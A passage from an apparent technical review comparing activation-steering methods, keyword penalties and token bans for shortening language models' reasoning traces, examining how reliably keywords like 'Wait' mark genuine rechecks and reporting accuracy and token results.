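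Researchers may also use the reasoning text to measure success. To measure length and accuracy, they need only a token counter and an answer key. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, mainly want a model to use a chosen reasoning strategy, so they use other language models to check whether the strategy appeared. Measuring success with the same keywords used for the labels would be risky, because a method could score well by suppressing those words while the model kept rechecking.

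Length and correctness are also properties of what a model writes, but a program can determine them without understanding the reasoning. For the trace about twelve pens, it could count the tokens and compare £8 with the answer key without detecting that three of the four thoughts were rechecks. A direction built from long and short traces therefore depends on the model's output, but not on anyone's reading of it. The criticism of SEAL applies only to labels that require reading the text.

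| Method | Source of the categories | How examples are sorted | Choice of layers and strength | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Reading traces | Keywords | Trial runs | Accuracy, tokens |
| ReflCtrl | Earlier accounts of reflection | Keywords | Trial runs | Accuracy, tokens, keyword-labelled text |
| CREST | Earlier studies of traces | Keywords | Probes trained on keyword labels, trial runs | Accuracy, tokens |
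| Venhoff and colleagues | Reading traces | GPT-4o reads them | Effect on word probabilities near labelled passages | Share of text showing the behaviour |
| Reflection Steering | Earlier accounts of rechecking | Prompts or text patterns, depending on the model | Counts of reflection markers, trial runs | Accuracy, tokens |
| SAE-Steering (Fang and colleagues) | Earlier studies of traces | Keywords from hand-picked passages, then GPT-4o | Checks for repetitive output | Language-model judges, accuracy |
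| Activation-Steered Compression (Azizi and colleagues) | Wordy or concise | Which model wrote the trace | Limit on the change in word probabilities | Accuracy, tokens |
| ThinkEdit | Long or short | Token count | Trial runs | Accuracy, tokens |

### Keyword lists

ReflCtrl uses a shorter list than SEAL. A thought counts as reflection if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively", so changes of approach and rechecks go into one group from the start. In the pens trace, this rule would catch "Wait, let me check that" but miss both later rechecks.

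*ReflCtrl* applies the rule to traces from GSM8K, records activations at the first token of each thought, and takes the difference in means. It steers at the same position in every layer except the first six and the last six, a range chosen by comparing accuracy. The keyword program, rather than a person, labels every thought, although *ReflCtrl* describes the calculation as needing no "labeled supervision".

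With strong steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote 43.2% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than 0.1 of a point of accuracy. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it wrote 32.2% fewer and lost 2.2 points. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 3.8 points on MATH-500. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 94.8% on the 399 problems it usually solved, but only from 12.5% to 12.3% on the 60 it usually failed. For this model, some of the suppressed checks were evidently preventing errors on easy questions.

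The researchers also used their keywords to check what steering had removed. In two small Qwen models, the text in thoughts labelled as reflection shrank by 75% to 85%, and other text by 34% to 44%. They conclude that steering targets reflection. But a recheck that begins with "Hmm" counts as ordinary reasoning here, as it did when they built the direction, so the comparison can't show whether unlabelled rechecks disappeared too.

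CREST is more closely related to SEAL. Its first author, Zhenyu Zhang, also worked on SEAL, and each of the ten items on CREST's keyword list either appears on SEAL's list or contains a phrase from it. CREST labels a thought "non-linear" if it contains any of the ten items and "linear" otherwise.

CREST uses the labels to choose which parts of the model to steer and to compute the steering direction. Each layer of a model contains several *attention heads*, units that draw information from earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues record every head's activation at the blank line that ends each thought, and train a separate probe on each head to predict the keyword label. They steer the heads whose probes are most accurate. For each of these heads, they average the activations over the non-linear thoughts and filter out some of the noise to get a direction. During a run, CREST removes the part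 of the head's activation that lies along this direction, then rescales what is left to the activation's original length. The number of heads to steer is therefore the only setting to tune, because there is no separate steering strength.

Some of the probes were more than 85% accurate, but as with SEAL's plot, the model may already have processed the keyword by then. A steering test is more informative. Changing the 7% of heads with the best probes altered the number of thoughts in a trace, while changing the worst 7% had little effect. So the keyword labels helped locate parts of the model that influence how long it reasons.

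Zhang and colleagues chose to steer about 38% of the heads after trials on problems from the 2022 to 2024 AIME competitions, which they also used in their final tests. On MATH-500, which they did not use in those trials, CREST cut the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 4,020 tokens to 2,661 and raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%. Their largest accuracy gain, from 72.5% to 90.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, was on a competition set of only 40 problems.

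The savings may not carry over to every model and test. Zhang and colleagues report 8.6% fewer tokens for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME problems, but when Hu and colleagues ran CREST with its default settings on Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning traces on MATH-500 became 8.0% longer.

### A language model as annotator

Venhoff and colleagues rely more on reading the reasoning text than the keyword methods do. They examined traces and named six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, recalling knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. GPT-4o then split each trace into passages and gave each passage one of these labels. They acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or found one that wasn't there.

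Venhoff and colleagues compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models' responses averaged 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. They also contained larger shares of backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples. The shares of deduction and restating the task were similar in both groups, so the researchers didn't steer those behaviors.

To build a vector for backtracking, they average activations over backtracking passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtract the average over the whole dataset. They choose a layer by *attribution patching*, which quickly estimates how much the model's next-word probabilities would change if the vector were added just before a labelled passage. They ignore early layers where the vectors closely resemble the model's representations of individual tokens, because such a vector might represent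 a word rather than a behaviour. For backtracking, they chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. Venhoff and colleagues did not measure how many tokens this saved or whether the answers stayed correct, and they capped every response at 1,000 tokens. Their work shows that directions made from a reader's labels can change behaviour, but not that they are a good way to shorten traces.

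### Labels from prompts

For Reflection Steering, Hu and colleagues labeled examples from Qwen3-30B-A3B by the type of prompt the model was given, without searching the trace. One set of prompts encouraged the model to reflect, and another told it to commit to its steps without revisiting them. This works only if the model follows the prompt, and such prompts had less effect on the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B. For those two models, Hu and colleagues separated reflective steps from others by searching the reasoning text with regular expressions, which are patterns that a program looks for.

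They then clean the difference in means in two stages. They first keep only the part of it that lies along the main directions in which the activations vary, which removes some noise. Then they remove the part that it shares with the average of all the labelled activations:

d = v − (μ · v)μ

where v is the difference after the noise removal and μ is the overall average, rescaled to length one. If v were (−2, 3) and μ were (1, 0), d would be (0, 3). Hu and colleagues use μ as a rough stand-in for general reasoning, since both groups of activations come from reasoning traces. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, leaving out this last step more than doubled the savings, from 20.9% to 43.4% of tokens, but reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 67.2%.

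They also read the reasoning text to choose layers, even for the model whose examples they sorted by prompt. On 20 problems, they steer one layer at a time at several strengths and count markers of verification, uncertainty, backtracking, self-correction and changes of strategy. They keep a layer only if stronger steering steadily lowers the count and the model never gets stuck repeating itself. This left 14 of 44 candidate layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2 of 34 in Qwen3-8B.

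Steering all 44 layers in the larger model saved about as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond but lowered accuracy to 66.7%. Which layers are steered therefore seems to matter, but steering 14 randomly chosen layers would have been a better comparison, because some of the benefit may come from changing fewer layers.

The main results show the change in reasoning tokens, then accuracy without and with steering.

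| Model | Source of labels | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Prompts | −21.8%, 95.1% to 94.9% | −21.0%, 71.9% to 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Regular expressions | −6.6%, 93.6% to 93.2% | −9.6%, 57.6% to 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Regular expressions | −26.4%, 75.6% to 74.8% | −15.8%, 65.2% to 63.1% |

The average saving is 16.9%. The largest and smallest savings both come from models whose labels came from regular expressions, so these results don't indicate that either source of labels is better. A proper test would use both sources on the same model.

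Hu and colleagues chose the steering strength for Qwen3-30B-A3B after seeing the model's results, which could make those results look better than they should. They therefore made no further changes to the procedure and ran it on 500 new problems. The model wrote 21.0% fewer reasoning tokens, almost the same reduction as before. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than one point.

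### Features chosen by the words they promote

SAE-Steering, a method from Fang and colleagues, steers with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They need text to find the few of the autoencoder's 65,536 features that control a given strategy, although they say the method removes the need for annotation.

The first author read 100 responses from Qwen3-8B and collected 50 passages for each of five strategies, which took three to four hours. The researchers picked a few keywords from the most frequent words in each collection. They chose "another", "example", "case" and "approach" for the strategy of verifying a result by another method. They then calculated which words each feature makes more likely, and kept a feature if at least two of the ten words it promotes most were keywords for the same strategy. This left 143 features for one model and 357 for another.

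In a second round, Fang and colleagues steered with each remaining feature and had GPT-4o compare the text with an unsteered continuation. They kept the feature that most often made the strategy more frequent. For the final tests, three language models made the same comparison and voted. Fang and colleagues therefore relied on reading the text both to search for features and to measure control, even though the features came from training without labels.

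They mainly encourage strategies to correct wrong answers. In one small experiment, they instead suppressed verification by subtracting its feature throughout each response to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B verified its work 9 times per response instead of 13, and the average trace shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem. The experiment is too small to show whether the method saves tokens without losing too much accuracy.

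### Labels from length

Activation-Steered Compression compares whole solutions instead of dividing a trace into kinds of thought. For each of 50 problems, Azizi and colleagues collect the model's own trace and a concise solution from GPT-4o, which they instruct to use mostly mathematics and little English. They feed both solutions through the model they want to steer, record the activation at the last token, and subtract the average for the model's own traces from the average for the GPT-4o solutions. They add the resulting vector at every token the model writes.

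They set the strength from the model's output probabilities. The rule limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the next-word probabilities with and without steering. Ignoring a correction for curvature, their formula comes to

γ ≈ 2√ε / a

where γ is the strength, ε is the permitted divergence, which they set at 0.001, and a is how much one unit of the vector changes the raw scores behind the probabilities. A vector with a strong effect on those scores gets a small γ. Nobody has to count "Wait" to use this rule.

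The savings are large. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 67.4% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B wrote 50.7% fewer and gained 0.4 points. ReflCtrl's strong setting saved 48.5% with the same Llama model on GSM8K, but accuracy fell by 1.75 points. These results show that a useful direction doesn't have to start from labelled rechecks, but they don't establish which method is better because the two groups generated text with different settings.

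Text still has a role here, because the instructions to GPT-4o describe what a less wasteful trace should look like. In the example Azizi and colleagues give, the model's trace has 603 tokens and includes a full recheck, while GPT-4o's has 251 tokens, mostly formulas, and no recheck. The method doesn't separate these differences, so the direction may capture less checking, less English or GPT-4o's style.

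ThinkEdit labels reasoning traces by length alone, without using keywords. Sun and colleagues ran models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and kept the traces with more than 1,000 tokens and those with fewer than 100. They averaged the activations over each trace, then over each group, and took the difference between the two group averages.

They wanted instead to prevent overly short reasoning, because they had noticed that very short traces were often wrong. Steering three models towards shorter reasoning consistently lowered accuracy on both grade-school and harder problems. Their final method therefore edits the weights of about 2% of the attention heads to weaken the tendency towards short reasoning. This raised accuracy by 2.4% overall and by 5.4% on short responses.

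The two methods probably affect accuracy differently because of the traces in their short groups. Sun and colleagues used traces of under 100 tokens, and reasoning that short often fails. Their short traces also came from different problems than the long ones, so the direction may partly reflect the type of question. Azizi and colleagues compared two full solutions to the same problem. A program with an answer key could produce a similar contrast without a second model by selecting the shortest and longest correct responses to each problem, like those that Lu and colleagues collected.

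Correctness can also help define the categories. *CATS* distinguishes redundancy that damages the final answer, such as drifting logic, from harmless repetition. An answer key can show that an answer is wrong, but a person or program usually has to read the trace to identify drifting logic as the cause.

Manifold Steering is harder to classify. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe overthinking in terms of what models write, including excessive validation loops. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), they find that overthinking occupies a small part of the space of possible activations, and they restrict their steering to that part to avoid noise. Zhang and colleagues mention this work when they discuss "length-aware" directions, which suggests that its labels depend at least partly on length.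 Because they mention it only in passing, and the labels may also depend on keywords, Manifold Steering is not in the table or the count below.

### How common is each source?

Five of the eight methods in the table depend on words to sort passages or pick features for every model they steer: SEAL, ReflCtrl, CREST, SAE-Steering and the method of Venhoff and colleagues. Reflection Steering does this for two of its three models and uses reflection markers to choose layers in all three. Only Activation-Steered Compression and ThinkEdit build their directions without searching the traces for particular behaviours.

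These eight are not a representative sample. Several cite or test one another because they all target reflection, so the sample favours methods that begin by finding reflection in the text. Fang and colleagues mention three other studies that contrast short and long responses. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) builds a vector from a single pair of long and short thoughts, and *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* learns a more flexible mapping from wordy to concise reasoning. RISE, which uses unlabelled features, and methods based on a model's confidence start from neither keywords nor length. Word-based labels are therefore common, but steering does not require them.

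Fang and colleagues object that contrasts between short and long responses mix several strategies and allow only coarse control, for example over length. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants a model to verify more and backtrack less, but it matters less to someone who only wants shorter traces, provided the answers stay correct.

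## Do the keywords pick out the behaviour they name?

Most of the methods above build their directions from words like "Wait", which is taken as a sign that the model is rechecking its work. The word might appear without any recheck, or the result of the recheck might have no effect on the rest of the reasoning. Researchers have tested how reliable these words are by comparing them with other readers' judgements, by running the model again from the same point, and by altering a passage to see whether the answer changes.

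### Agreement between readers

*ReflCtrl* checked its four keywords against a judge, the larger open model Qwen3-32B, on 28,413 thoughts from grade-school problems. It reports that the keywords and the judge agreed on 87.3% of the thoughts. But most thoughts are ordinary reasoning, so a program that never reported a recheck would have agreed with the judge 82.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge accepted 64.8% of the thoughts that the keywords flagged as rechecks, and the keywords found only 59.0% of the thoughts that the judge flagged.

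The judge and the keyword rule disagree partly because the judge was asked to flag only the thought where a stretch of reflection begins, while the keyword rule flags every thought that contains a keyword. In the trace about twelve pens, the judge should flag the second thought but not the two rechecks that follow, because they continue the same stretch. The 64.8% therefore understates how often a flagged thought is a recheck. The keyword rule's misses are harder to explain this way. Some began with phrases outside the list, such as "Hold on, is that right?", and others had no telltale phrase at all.

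These errors made little difference to the steering direction. When the researchers rebuilt it from the judge's labels, its average cosine similarity with the keyword direction was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With moderate steering on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 1,033 tokens with 89.5% accuracy using the keyword direction, and 1,041 tokens with 88.6% accuracy using the judge's. On MATH-500, the judge's direction cut another 359 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, much as slightly stronger steering might. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that SEAL's rules needn't be precise.

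For RISE, Zhang and colleagues compared SEAL's 17 keywords with three language models: GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of thoughts, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. Zhang and colleagues give no figure corrected for chance, so it is unclear how much of the 85% comes from easy cases. Readers can also agree on finer distinctions. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a human expert and a language model sorted 1,000 reflective steps into types that include corrective rechecks, confirmatory rechecks and rethinks, and agreed on 88.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.81.

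Agreement of this kind shows that readers label the text consistently, but it can't show that the label matches the model's computation, because every reader works from the same words. Suppose two models both write "Wait, let me check that. 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8." One would change its answer if the check came out differently, and the other would say £8 regardless. Every competent reader would give the two passages the same label. The judges in RISE depended even more on wording, because they saw each thought without the rest of the trace.

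### Running the model again from the same point

Zhuang and colleagues tested how often a labelled behaviour reappears when the model continues again from the same point. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's work on 100 MATH problems, they took 541 places, which they call *boundaries*, where the model had begun a paragraph that a keyword rule labelled reflection or transition. They gave the model the text up to each boundary and had it write ten continuations of at most 128 tokens, with some randomness in its choice of words. The boundary's stability score is the share of those continuations in which the behaviour appeared again.

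The behaviour seldom came back. On average it did so one time in six (a score of 0.167), and at 292 of the boundaries (54%) it never did. Only 36 boundaries (6.7%) reached 0.8, the threshold Zhuang and colleagues chose for calling a boundary stable. They conclude that it is overwhelmingly wrong to assume that every keyword match marks a genuine behavioural signal, and describe many of the matches as coincidental.

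The numbers don't support the word "coincidental". A paragraph that rechecks earlier work is a recheck, however unlikely the model was to write it, so an unstable boundary can still be correctly labelled. To find out how many labels were wrong, someone would have to read the original paragraphs, as the judge did for *ReflCtrl*.

The way Zhuang and colleagues scored the continuations further limits the test. They describe no separate judge for the new text and define a behaviour boundary only by the keyword rule, so the stability score appears to measure how often a keyword returns. A continuation that rechecks the work after "Hmm" would count as a failure, and so would one that needs more than 128 tokens to reach its keyword. A model that habitually writes "Wait" before carrying on as normal would score high without checking anything.

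Ten continuations are also a small sample. Zhuang and colleagues put the standard error of a score at up to 0.16, and a boundary that scored zero could easily have a true rate of one in five. But the model is clearly much more likely to recheck after some paragraph openings than after others. If every boundary had the same one-in-six chance of a recheck, about 16% of them would have scored zero, whereas 54% did.

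*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. It used a language model to find reflections that merely affirm earlier work, some of which contain no signal word. It then restarted the reasoning model from the start of a sample of 20 of these reflections and from other reflections. The model was less likely to reflect again where the original reflection had only affirmed earlier work.

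### How unstable boundaries could weaken a direction

Instability matters for building a steering direction even when the labels are right. Zhuang and colleagues read the activation at the start of the paragraph and want it to represent a model that is about to recheck. If the model was unlikely to recheck at that point, the activation is a poor example. They describe the activation at a boundary as

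h = zδ + context + noise

where δ is the shift that goes with rechecking, z is 1 if the model is committed to rechecking and 0 otherwise, and the context term covers the problem and the stage of the reasoning. The chance that z is 1 is the boundary's trigger probability p, which the stability score estimates. Ordinary paragraphs have no δ term.

If the context terms cancel and the noise averages out, the difference in means is p̄δ, where p̄ is the average trigger probability. With p̄ = 0.167, the vector contains only a sixth of the full shift. The smaller size is harmless by itself, because Zhuang and colleagues rescale the vector to a fixed length, but anything that doesn't cancel distorts the direction more when p̄ is small. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the shift towards rechecking was (−2, 3), and a sixth of it is about (−0.33, 0.5). If leftover noise adds (0.5,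 0.5), the result is (0.17, 1), and its first number has the wrong sign. With p̄ = 0.9, the same noise gives (−1.3, 3.2), which is close to the right direction.

Their remedy, *stability filtering*, keeps only the boundaries with scores of at least 0.8. The 36 remaining boundaries have an average score of about 0.9, so the signal grows by a factor of 0.9 / 0.167, or 5.4.

This factor doesn't account for the noise added by discarding 505 boundaries. Independent noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an average over 36 boundaries is about 3.9 times as noisy as one over 541, and the net improvement would be closer to 1.4. Another problem is that Zhuang and colleagues take z from the activation at the paragraph's first token in the original trace, and that token may be "Wait" itself. The activation would then reflect a choice the model had already made, while the stability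 score measures how often it would make such a choice again. If so, SEAL's vector may contain more of the shift than the average score of one in six suggests.

### Most of the gain came from choosing examples

Zhuang and colleagues tested the filter separately from a second change, *content projection*, which is meant to remove traces of the subject matter from the steering vector. They gave the model only the questions, found the four main directions in which its activations varied, and removed those directions from the vector. All the vectors below steer the same model on MATH-500, with responses capped at 1,024 tokens.

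| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% |
| SEAL, all 541 boundaries | 42.6% |
| 36 boundaries chosen at random, average of five draws | 42.5% |
| Content projection only | 44.2% |
| All boundaries, weighted by stability | 44.8% |
| Stability filter only | 49.6% |
| Filter and projection | 50.4% |

The filter alone accounts for 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained over SEAL. Adding the projection brings another 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. So most of the improvement in this activation-based method came from running the model repeatedly and looking at what it wrote, and very little from working on the activations. The filter needs no access to the model's internals, though it uses information that a single trace doesn't contain.

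The random draws rule out that a smaller set of boundaries is better in itself. They also cast doubt on the noise explanation. If random noise were spoiling SEAL's vector, using 36 random boundaries instead of 541 should have made it much worse, yet accuracy stayed the same. Systematic contamination fits the results better, because averaging over more boundaries wouldn't remove it. For example, rechecks may tend to come late or at difficult moments. The projection targets the subject of the question, so it would leave most of such a difference in place.

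The gain is probably somewhat overstated. Zhuang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 by comparing accuracy on MATH-500, the same problems they used for the final results. The tight cap also favours any vector that makes the model finish sooner. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the full method reached 78.4%, 5.0 points above SEAL, compared with 67.2% for a prompt asking for less reflection. The same vector also beat SEAL's by 5 and 6 points on two related models, without being extracted again. On the source model, responses averaged 1,008 words with the full method and 1,103 with SEAL, and contained about as many reflection keywords. The filter therefore seems to improve accuracy more than it shortens traces.

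A probe gives some evidence that stability corresponds to something in the activations. Zhuang and colleagues trained it to distinguish boundaries from ordinary paragraphs. Its average confidence in identifying boundaries was 0.942 for the most stable group and 0.721 for the least stable. The correlation with stability was weak, at 0.165, and the probe used only 110 boundaries. The probe usually distinguished even the least stable boundaries from ordinary paragraphs, which suggests that they weren't just coincidental keyword matches, although it may have been detecting their position, their difficulty or an opening word such as "Wait".

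These results seem to conflict with *ReflCtrl*, where replacing the keyword labels with a judge's hardly changed the steering, but the two experiments changed different things. A judge corrects labels for text the model has already written, so it keeps a recheck that the model would make only one time in six. Stability filtering discards that recheck even though its label is correct. How likely the model was to recheck may matter more for building a steering direction than whether each label is accurate.

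### Does the answer depend on the recheck?

A correctly labelled, highly stable recheck could still have no effect on the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of a single step, which they define as one sentence of the trace. They stop the trace right after the step, add "The final result is", and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after its full trace. Then they shift the step's numbers by one, two or three and measure the probability again.

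On its own, this test would be unfair to rechecks. In the pens trace, altering the second thought would hardly matter, because the first thought already gives £8. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well. If the model relies on the recheck, an intact copy should now pull the answer back towards £8. Their *True-Thinking Score* averages the two effects, ignoring their signs:

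score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

If altering the recheck lowered the probability of £8 by 0.02 in the first case and by 0.50 in the second, the score would be 0.26. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it has minimal effect, and generally use a score of 0.005 as the limit.

On MATH problems, the share of steps below that threshold was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters), and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The effects are concentrated in a few steps. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked on AIME problems, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

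Some rechecks are decorative too. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates the length to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. A reader would be right to call this a recheck, but the model's answer didn't depend on it.

Such cases were a minority among rechecks. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Zhao and colleagues reported that about 12% of self-verification steps from the Qwen model and 21% from a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005. The rest had some measurable effect, though a score just above 0.005 is still tiny. On this evidence, a method that suppresses everything after "Wait" will remove text the model uses as well as text it doesn't.

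The score measures the answer immediately after the step, so it wouldn't capture a recheck that leads the model to correct itself several sentences later. When a step contains no numbers, Zhao and colleagues delete it instead of altering it, which is a cruder test. They describe the score as an approximate probe, not a definitive record of the model's reasoning.

Their pruning experiment suggests that it is accurate enough to be useful. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and asked for the answer again, accuracy on MATH largely held up, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about two thirds of 732, so the saving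 is one third.)

The scores can also replace a reader's labels in computing a steering direction. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activation of steps with a score of zero from that of steps scoring at least 0.9. They tested the resulting direction on cases where the model wrote a correct recheck but still followed the altered numbers earlier in the trace. Adding the direction to the recheck led the model to the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. This direction changes whether the model uses a recheck it has already written, which SEAL's direction isn't designed to do.

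Other studies compare answers before and after the model rechecks them. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds, across several models and datasets, that reasoning after the first candidate answer rarely changes it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after an initial answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by correcting the format. These results agree with Vitenko's finding that most checks on a correct answer leave it unchanged. But both studies concern checks made after an answer, and a check halfway through a calculation is more likely to affect the result.

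Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, look for the moment when a model settles on its answer. They convert the model's activations at each step into word probabilities, as if it were about to answer, and count the model as committed when the correct answer's probability is above 0.3. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, this signal and the written trace agreed on whether the model had reached the answer in only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors flagged, the signal barely changed while the model kept writing.

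The detectors define this group by its lack of movement, so the finding that the committed answer never changed during these steps adds little. In a more independent test, Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that fell only into this group, and accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. So a model can lose some of its reasoning text without harm, and the activations help locate that text.

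Much of that text may contain no keyword. When Zhao and colleagues sorted low-scoring steps by type, calculations made up the largest group, ahead of verification. They too sorted the steps partly by words, such as "check" and "verify". SEAL would label a calculation without a keyword as execution, the kind of thought it steers the model towards.

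## Can the same savings be had by acting on the words alone?

One way to test whether steering has a practical advantage is to make the keywords harder for the model to write, without using activations. Researchers have tried word penalties, bans and plain instructions, and a few have tested these on the same problems as a steering method.

### How a token penalty works

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. A token penalty subtracts an amount λ from the logits of the chosen words, which shrinks the odds of picking one of them:

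new odds = old odds × e^(−λ)

Suppose a model would write "Wait" with a probability of 88%. The odds are 0.88 / 0.12, or 7.3. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a penalty of 3 against thought-switching. Here, that penalty would multiply the odds by 0.05, to 0.37, and lower the probability to 27%, so many checks would still get through. A penalty of 10 would lower the probability to about 0.03%, which is close to a ban.

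Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the 88% figure in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* as an average over 492 places where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote "wait", all in the responses that used the word most. They also inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and the model's probability of writing the word rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Blocking one "wait" may therefore prevent several later ones.

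Penalizing eight words and phrases, including "wait", "but" and "maybe", shortened the model's output on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens per response, with little change in accuracy. The share of failures attributed to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%.

The effect of penalizing words in a reasoning trace depends on which words are penalized, so traces don't shorten just because the penalty disturbs the model's word choice. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tests this on models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Penalizing 50 markers of hesitation and redirection maintained or raised accuracy at every penalty strength, while penalizing 50 random tokens left the results close to those of the unpenalized model.

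### NoWait

In June 2025, Chenlong Wang, Feng and colleagues went further with NoWait, a method that bans the words altogether, described in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. (A different Wang, Yue Wang, led the study of thought-switching.)

To find the words, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and collected the most frequent words. They say the list has 15 words, but the printed list has 17. It includes "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any". The most common English words, such as "the", are missing, so they must have counted only the words at the start of passages or filtered the results.

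For each model, a program then finds every token in the vocabulary that contains a listed word, including variants such as "WAIT". A person removes false matches like "Ohio", which contains "oh". During a run, NoWait sets the logits of the matched tokens that are left to a large negative number. The method doesn't require labeled thoughts or recorded activations.

These are some of the results, without and with the ban:

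| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25% to 95.50% | 7,542 to 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.33% to 71.33% | 14,142 to 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% to 68.00% | 15,240 to 10,548 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.33% to 62.67% | 16,257 to 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% to 64.44% | 14,987 to 12,930 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.75% to 27.50% | 5,734 to 2,269 |

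QwQ-32B's gain of 1.33 points on AIME 2025 is two more correct answers in 150 attempts, since the benchmark has 30 problems and the researchers ran it five times. The 31% saving in tokens is more convincing. The researchers took the word list from the same problems, but this probably gave little advantage, because counting words doesn't reveal which answers are right.

In the last row, the ban removed 60% of Kimi-VL's tokens but lowered its accuracy by 7.25 points on EMMA-mini, a test of visual reasoning. The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason from other models' traces, also lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 under the ban. NoWait's developers suggest that such models depend on the trace structure they learned and fail to check their work without the banned words.

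Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) got worse results in *ThinkBrake*, where they ran NoWait on six models. Even with a large model, Qwen3-32B, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 68.3% to 56.7%, while token use fell by only 10.6%. Accuracy fell in all 12 of their AIME comparisons, by nine points on average. They describe 32 runs of these tests, but every NoWait score is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a single run, so each individual drop is uncertain. On MATH-500, the ban saved between 18% and 31% of tokens, and accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +1.1 points. A ban therefore seems to reduce accuracy much more on the hardest problems than on those the model usually solves.

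### SEAL against a penalty

The closest direct test comes from SEAL's developers. Chen and colleagues lowered the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and compared the results with steering. They tried penalties of 1, 3, 10 and 20, and 3 generally worked best. Each cell shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500:

| Model and decoding | Baseline | Penalty | SEAL | Penalty's share of SEAL's saving |
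|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 | 86% |
| 7B, greedy | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, greedy | 90.4%, 2,113 | 89.4%, 1,966 | 91.0%, 1,716 | 37% |
| 1.5B, sampled | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 | 77% |
| 7B, sampled | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 | 79% |
| QwQ-32B, sampled | 91.1%, 3,650 | 92.1%, 3,150 | 92.5%, 3,160 | 102% |

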